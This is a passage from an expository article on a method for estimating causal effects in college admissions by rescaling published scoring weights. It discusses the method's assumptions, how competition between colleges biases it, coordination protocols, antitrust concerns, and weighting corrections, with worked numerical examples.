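Here α measures how much each weight improves the prospects of the students admitted, and γ measures how much applicants care about their predicted grade. The same weights best serve both goals only if α points in the same direction as ℰℰᵀθ*, the weights that encourage the most useful effort. A college can find the best weights without knowing any of these quantities, by regressing the average grades of its admitted students on the weights it has tried.

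In the simulation, admitted students' college grades averaged 2.530 under these weights and 2.511 under either the true causal coefficients or the ordinary regression coefficients (each figure has a standard error of 0.006). Using these weights instead of the causal coefficients therefore raised the simulated average by less than 1%.

Pursuing that small gain can harm applicants. In the table, moving the weights from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) takes places from all 25 disadvantaged students with good school grades and gives those places to advantaged students with poor school grades. In other cases, the college's preferred weights could discourage useful effort altogether. Vo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could forbid this by requiring the weights to have a positive product with ℰℰᵀθ*, so that the effort they encourage raises college grades. The college has to know ℰℰᵀθ* to comply, which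 is one reason to run the paired rounds. With a small change, the estimator can find ℰℰᵀθ* directly.

### Applicants who respond differently

The proof depends heavily on its first step, which assumes that everyone improves by the same amount. Vo and colleagues, in a later study of loan applicants, call this assumption convenient but rarely realistic. In the admissions paper, the researchers tested it by gradually adding random differences to how applicants convert effort into features, up to the differences in the original simulation by Harris and colleagues, which depend on background. They also made the link between baselines and final features nonlinear, since real scores have a maximum. The new estimator became less accurate in both tests but did no worse than ordinary regression or two-stage least squares, which is only mildly reassuring because both of those methods are biased to begin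 with.

The error can be large. Suppose a weight of 1 on school grades raises those grades by 0.9 for advantaged applicants and by 0.3 for disadvantaged ones.

| Applicants | School grades, weights (0, 1) | School grades, weights (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, baseline 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Advantaged, baseline 1 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Disadvantaged, baseline 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disadvantaged, baseline 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

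With weights (0, 1), the top half is everyone with a baseline of 2. With weights (0, 2), it is all the advantaged applicants. Average school grades among the admitted rise from 2.6 to 3.3, and average college grades from 2.30 to 3.15. If the college already knows from another pair that test scores have no effect, it will estimate the effect of school grades as 0.85/0.7, or about 1.2, when the true value is 0.5.

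Doubling the weights doubles what baselines contribute to the score but quadruples what effort contributes. If applicants respond equally, effort adds the same amount to every score and the ranking stays the same, but if they respond unequally, larger weights favour those who respond most. More cautious changes do not solve this in general, because they reduce the change in features along with the change in who gets in.

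Students are likely to respond unequally to admissions rules. Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, model students who can take a test twice, and assume that studying and retaking are both less burdensome for wealthier students. They compare two common rules. One counts a student's best complete attempt. The other, superscoring, combines the student's best mathematics and verbal scores across attempts. Superscoring inflates scores more because students can keep a lucky result in one subject while retrying the other. This favours students who can afford to retake the test.

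Retakes also show why the response to a weight may not be proportional to it. Suppose a second attempt would raise a test score by 50 points, or 0.5 in the units used here, and the burden of retaking is equivalent to 0.3 for a wealthy applicant and 0.8 for a poorer one. With a test weight of 1, the retake is worth 0.5, so only the wealthy applicant takes it. With a weight of 2, it is worth 1.0, so both take it. The larger weight therefore reduces the advantage of the wealthy instead of increasing it. Without knowing the burden on each applicant, a college could not predict even the direction of the bias.

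Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, allow applicants to differ. Places are limited in their model, so the score needed for a place depends on how everyone responds to the selection rule. They show that with many applicants this threshold settles near a predictable level, which lets them estimate how a small change in the rule would affect the decision-maker's goal. That estimate can help a college improve its rule, but it does not show how much each feature matters for college grades.

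### Applicants who care only about getting in

The model also assumes that applicants want a high predicted grade for its own sake. This might be true if scholarships rose with the prediction, but most applicants probably care more about getting in.

In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) analyse applicants who weigh only their chance of admission against the effort it takes. When a school admits the top scorers, those who would rank below the cut-off make no extra effort. Those just above it work hardest, because they must stay ahead of the people below, and more skilled applicants need less effort to reach the same score. If applicants differ only in skill, this unequal effort doesn't change who gets in.

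The method of Vo and colleagues has a more basic problem, which follows from the definition of ranking selection. Changing all the weights proportionally keeps the hidden causes constant, but it also removes the incentive that was supposed to change applicants' features. For example, doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves all ranks unchanged, whatever effort applicants make, so applicants who care only about rank have no reason to respond. The average features and grades of admitted students then stay the same, and the equation reduces to 0 = 0.

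A college can detect this problem by checking whether its admitted students' features change when it scales the weights. If they don't, relevance fails and the college learns nothing about the coefficients. The method could still work if applicants respond to the published numbers without thinking about their rivals, for example by studying more because each extra point of school grades now adds twice as much to their score.

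### Letting chance decide some places

With a lottery, a college would not need equal effort or proportional weights. Under the formal definition of ranking selection, admission is already a lottery in which the college knows each applicant's chance. The college could weight each admitted student's college grades by one divided by that chance, as online services do when they evaluate a new algorithm from old clicks. The weighted average estimates what college grades would have been if everyone had been admitted, so the original method of Harris and colleagues works again. This derivation also goes beyond the paper.

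Applicants near the bottom of the ranking have almost no chance of admission under that definition, so the few who got in would have very large weights. Guaranteeing every applicant at least a 5% chance would limit the weights to 20. Weighting cannot correct for selection under the rule of admitting the top half, because the rejected applicants had no chance of admission.

A college could also rank applicants for most of its places and fill a few by drawing at random from all applicants. The grades of the students admitted by lottery would then represent the whole applicant pool, like the random quarter in the simulation by Vo and colleagues. The college would have to admit some applicants it expects to do badly, and it would need enough lottery places for a precise estimate. The students drawn would also have to enrol, which is less certain when they have offers from other colleges.

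## Several colleges choosing among the same applicants

The paired-rounds method of Vo and colleagues assumes that everyone a college admits enrols, but most applicants apply to several colleges and attend only one. Vo and colleagues therefore extend their model to several colleges that publish weights at the same time. A college can then get wrong estimates even if it rescales its own weights exactly as the method requires, because its rivals' rules also affect who enrols.

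### How a rival's rule affects a college's records

Applicants send the same test scores and school grades to every college, so effort meant for one college changes what the others see. In the model, applicants' features are

$$x=b+\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^{\top}\sum_j\gamma_j\theta_j$$

where θⱼ is the set of weights at college j and γⱼ is how much applicants care about that college's prediction. A college therefore can't predict its applicants' features from its own weights. This alone would not bias the method, which uses the features that students actually have. The bias comes from enrolment, because a college sees grades only for students who accept its offer, and their decision depends on their other offers.

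Suppose 400 people apply to colleges A and B. Half are advantaged, with a baseline test score of 10 (in hundreds of points) and an o of 1.5. The other half have a baseline test score of 8 and an o of 0.5. In each group, half have school grades of 2 and the rest have 1. As before, only school grades affect college grades, by 0.5 per point. Applicants care equally about both colleges, so a weight of 1 on a feature at either college raises that feature by 0.5. Each college admits the top half, and students with two offers choose by coin flip.

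College A doubles its weights from (0, 1) to (0, 2). These are the averages for the students who enrol there:

| Weights at A | Weights at B | Advantaged / disadvantaged students | Test score | School grades | o | College grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 50 / 100 | 9.17 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 |
| (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 50 / 100 | 9.17 | 3.0 | 0.83 | 2.33 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 50 / 100 | 9.67 | 3.0 | 0.83 | 2.33 |
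| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 50 / 50 | 9.00 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 2.75 |

If B keeps its weights or doubles them, o stays the same at A, and A gets a correct equation. If B starts selecting on school grades, it attracts 50 disadvantaged students who would have gone to A. College grades at A then rise by 0.67 while school grades rise by 1. Even if A already knows that test scores have no effect, it will estimate the effect of school grades as 0.67 instead of 0.5.

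### The cooperative protocol

Vo and colleagues propose that the colleges coordinate. In their cooperative protocol, every college uses ranking selection and multiplies its weights by a positive number between the same two rounds. The number can differ between colleges, so one might double its weights while another halves them. The extended theorem is that, under this protocol, the change in average college grades at each college between the two rounds equals the change in its students' average features times that college's causal coefficients.

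The proof follows an applicant with baseline b through both rounds:

1. As in the single-college proof, equal effort and rescaled weights leave the applicant's chance of an offer from each college unchanged.
2. Which college the applicant attends depends only on the set of offers they receive. The chance of enrolling at college i is therefore

$$P(Z=i\mid b)=\sum_w P(Z=i\mid w)\prod_j P(W_j=w_j\mid b)$$

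where Z is the college attended, Wⱼ is 1 if college j makes an offer, and the sum runs over every possible set of offers w. Nothing on the right-hand side changes between the rounds.

3. The students who enrol at each college therefore have the same distribution of baselines in both rounds, and so the same average o, which cancels in the difference.

The product in the formula treats the colleges' offers as independent given the applicant's baseline. This may be false if colleges judge applicants in similar ways. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models both possibilities for firms that interview the same candidates. Suppose two firms interview someone who has a 50% chance of passing each interview and who, given two offers, is equally likely to accept either. Each firm hires that person with probability 37.5% if the interview results are independent,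 but 25% if they always agree.

The theorem doesn't require offers to be independent. They can be correlated if the correlation is the same in both rounds, since the chance of enrolling at each college then stays the same. A problem would arise if, for instance, B adopted A's essay-scoring software between the rounds. Borderline applicants would then become less likely to enrol at A, while those certain of both offers would be as likely as before.

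The proof also suggests a way to detect interference. If its assumptions hold, all enrolled students' features shift by the same amount, so the number who enrol and the spread of their features should change only by chance. In the example, enrolment at A falls from 150 to 100 when B switches its rule. Passing this check doesn't prove that hidden causes stayed the same.

### Simulations with two and three colleges

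Vo and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated applicants like those in their earlier experiments. Each college admitted the top half, and students with several offers chose one uniformly at random. When two colleges published their rescaled weights in the same rounds, both colleges' estimates converged to the true coefficients. When the colleges rescaled on different schedules, the estimates remained biased.

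In a second simulation, two of three colleges coordinated while the third either followed its own schedule or joined them. After 100 rounds, the third college's estimates were much more accurate if it had joined, and the other two also benefited.

These simulations satisfy the theorem's assumptions about applicants. The researchers tested what happens when applicants respond differently, but only for a single college. The outsider is also unusually disruptive because it draws new weights at random from a wide range. A real college would probably change its rule less.

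An outsider causes more bias when it attracts more students. If only a tenth of the students with two offers chose B in the example, and applicants' effort reflected this preference, B's switch would give A an estimate of 0.53 instead of 0.67. A coalition of the colleges that compete most for the same students could therefore remove much of the bias. But the remaining error is larger when a college makes a smaller change to its weight. If A raised its weight from 1 to 1.1, the estimate would be 0.64 even with this weaker rival.

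Nobody appears to have tested the protocol with real colleges. Related work on competition is also mainly theoretical. *Causal Inference from Competing Treatments* (Stoica, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses game theory to analyse experiments by competing organisations. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models rejected candidates who try to improve when only a fraction can succeed. Vo and colleagues' model leaves out this rivalry between candidates.

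### Taking turns

The other colleges don't need to experiment under this protocol. They only need to use ranking selection and keep their weights the same for two rounds. Keeping the weights the same counts as multiplying them by 1, which the definition allows.

Colleges could use this by taking turns changing their weights. The paper doesn't propose such a schedule, but it follows from the theorem. In the first round of the example, A uses (0, 1) and B uses (1, 0). In the second, only A doubles its weights, which raises school grades by 0.5 and college grades by 0.25. In the third, A returns to its original weights and B doubles its own. Test scores are then 0.5 higher than in the first round, and college grades are the same. College A has now learned both coefficients in three rounds, while a college working alone needs four.

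With ten features and ten colleges whose weights differ enough, 11 rounds would be enough instead of 20. Every college can learn from every round, including those in which a rival made the change. The applicants must still come from the same population in every round, which is doubtful over 11 years.

Simultaneous changes can also cancel out. If A doubles its weights from (0, 1) to (0, 2) while B halves its weights from (0, 2) to (0, 1), applicants who care equally about both colleges have no reason to change their effort. Neither college then learns anything, even though both followed the protocol.

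### Applicants who want different colleges

The proof requires all applicants to care equally about any given college's prediction. Vo and colleagues suggest that these shared preferences might reflect the colleges' prestige. But applicants also care about location, subjects and cost. School lists vary greatly in New York's high school data, which suggests that shared preferences are unrealistic.

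Suppose advantaged applicants care only about college A, disadvantaged applicants care only about college B, and applicants raise each feature by the weight their preferred college gives it. B keeps its weights at (1, 0), while A triples its weights from (0, 0.5) to (0, 1.5). Only advantaged applicants respond by improving their school grades. A used to admit everyone with baseline school grades of 2, but now it admits all the advantaged applicants. Among A's students, average school grades rise from 2.25 to 3.0 and average college grades rise from 2.125 to 3.0, so A estimates an effect of about 1.2 instead of 0.5, even though everyone gains equally from an hour of study.

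The assumption about enrolment is easier to relax. Poorer students can choose differently from richer ones with the same offers, as long as each group chooses in the same way in both rounds. Scholarships that rise with the predicted grade would violate this condition. If A doubled its weights, its predictions and scholarships would rise, and some students would choose A instead of B. But the method works only if applicants care about the prediction itself and not just their rank, and such scholarships are one of the few reasons they would.

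### Whether rivals would cooperate

More accurate coefficients may not help a college much. In a simulation with two colleges, where the second used the weights that served it best, the first college's students had average college grades of 2.53 when it also used its own best weights and 2.51 when it used the estimated causal coefficients. Each average has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference could easily be chance. A college also doesn't need the coefficients to find its best weights, which Vo and colleagues estimate from rounds in which the rival's weights stay the same.

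Competition may also push colleges towards worse selection rules. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (2025) models firms that choose tests knowing that the choice affects who applies. When they all settle on the same strategy, they do no better than they would without test results. If real applicants also chose colleges by their selection rules, a college that changed its weights for an experiment could attract different applicants, which would invalidate the comparison.

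Vo and colleagues therefore want a regulator to organise the protocol. The regulator would use the coefficients to check that each college's weights encourage useful effort. It could also tell applicants which colleges reward similar preparation, since preparing for one college can be of little use at another.

They argue that a regulator could check each college separately if the effects of the colleges' rules on their students' prospects (their college grades without any extra effort) add up. The example violates this condition. When B switches from tests to school grades, the prospects of A's students rise by 0.17 if A selects on school grades but fall by 0.08 if A selects on tests. Rules that look acceptable when checked separately could therefore have unexpected effects together.

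### Competition law

American colleges have reason to be careful about private agreements. In a 2022 lawsuit, students accused elite universities of suppressing competition by agreeing on common methods for calculating financial need. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026), the five universities that had not settled could face about $2 billion in damages. They deny wrongdoing, and a judge has postponed the trial while an appeals court reviews findings that let the case proceed as a class action (Law360, *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*).

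In a second lawsuit, students allege that 32 selective colleges used early decision, in which applicants commit to attending if admitted, to reduce competition and raise prices. A federal judge let the case proceed in August 2026 but dismissed the claims against two application platforms and the colleges' former consortium, according to Higher Ed Dive.

Neither case has established that coordinated scoring weights would be illegal. The protocol doesn't set tuition or aid, and colleges could keep different rules. But the weights affect which students each college gets, so an agreement about them could still attract a legal challenge.

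Lawmakers could explicitly permit the experiment. The universities in the first case relied on a temporary exemption for colleges that admit all students without regard to financial need. The plaintiffs argued that the universities did not meet this condition, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge allows antitrust lawsuit against 17 elite universities to move forward*. An exemption for the protocol would therefore have to define precisely what colleges may coordinate.

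A trial within one university would not require an agreement between rival universities. Vo and colleagues illustrate their model with statistics and cybersecurity departments that compete for the same students, and a university could schedule changes to both departments' rules. Other universities would still compete for those students, but the trial could show whether coordination helps.

### Asking students about their other offers

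A college might also correct for its rivals without coordinating with them. Baek and colleagues show that firms generally can't infer competition for particular candidates from their own past data, and they recommend that hiring platforms provide this information. A college could ask the students it admits, including those who decline, which other offers they received.

In the example, students with offers from both colleges choose A half the time, so A can give those who enroll a weight of two and students with no other offer a weight of one. Before B switches its rule, A enrolls 50 advantaged students with two offers and 100 disadvantaged students with one. After the switch, it enrolls 50 of each, all with two offers. Each group therefore has a weighted total of 100 in both rounds, so the average o stays at 1.0 and the estimated effect of school grades is 0.5, the correct value.

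This correction, which goes beyond the paper, uses the same inverse-probability weighting as the evaluations of recommendation systems. College A must still use ranking selection and rescale its own weights, and applicants must all respond equally, but College B can change its rule in any way. The correction also requires honest answers, and students with the same offers must be equally likely to choose A regardless of their hidden traits. The estimate becomes unreliable if nearly everyone with an offer from B goes there.
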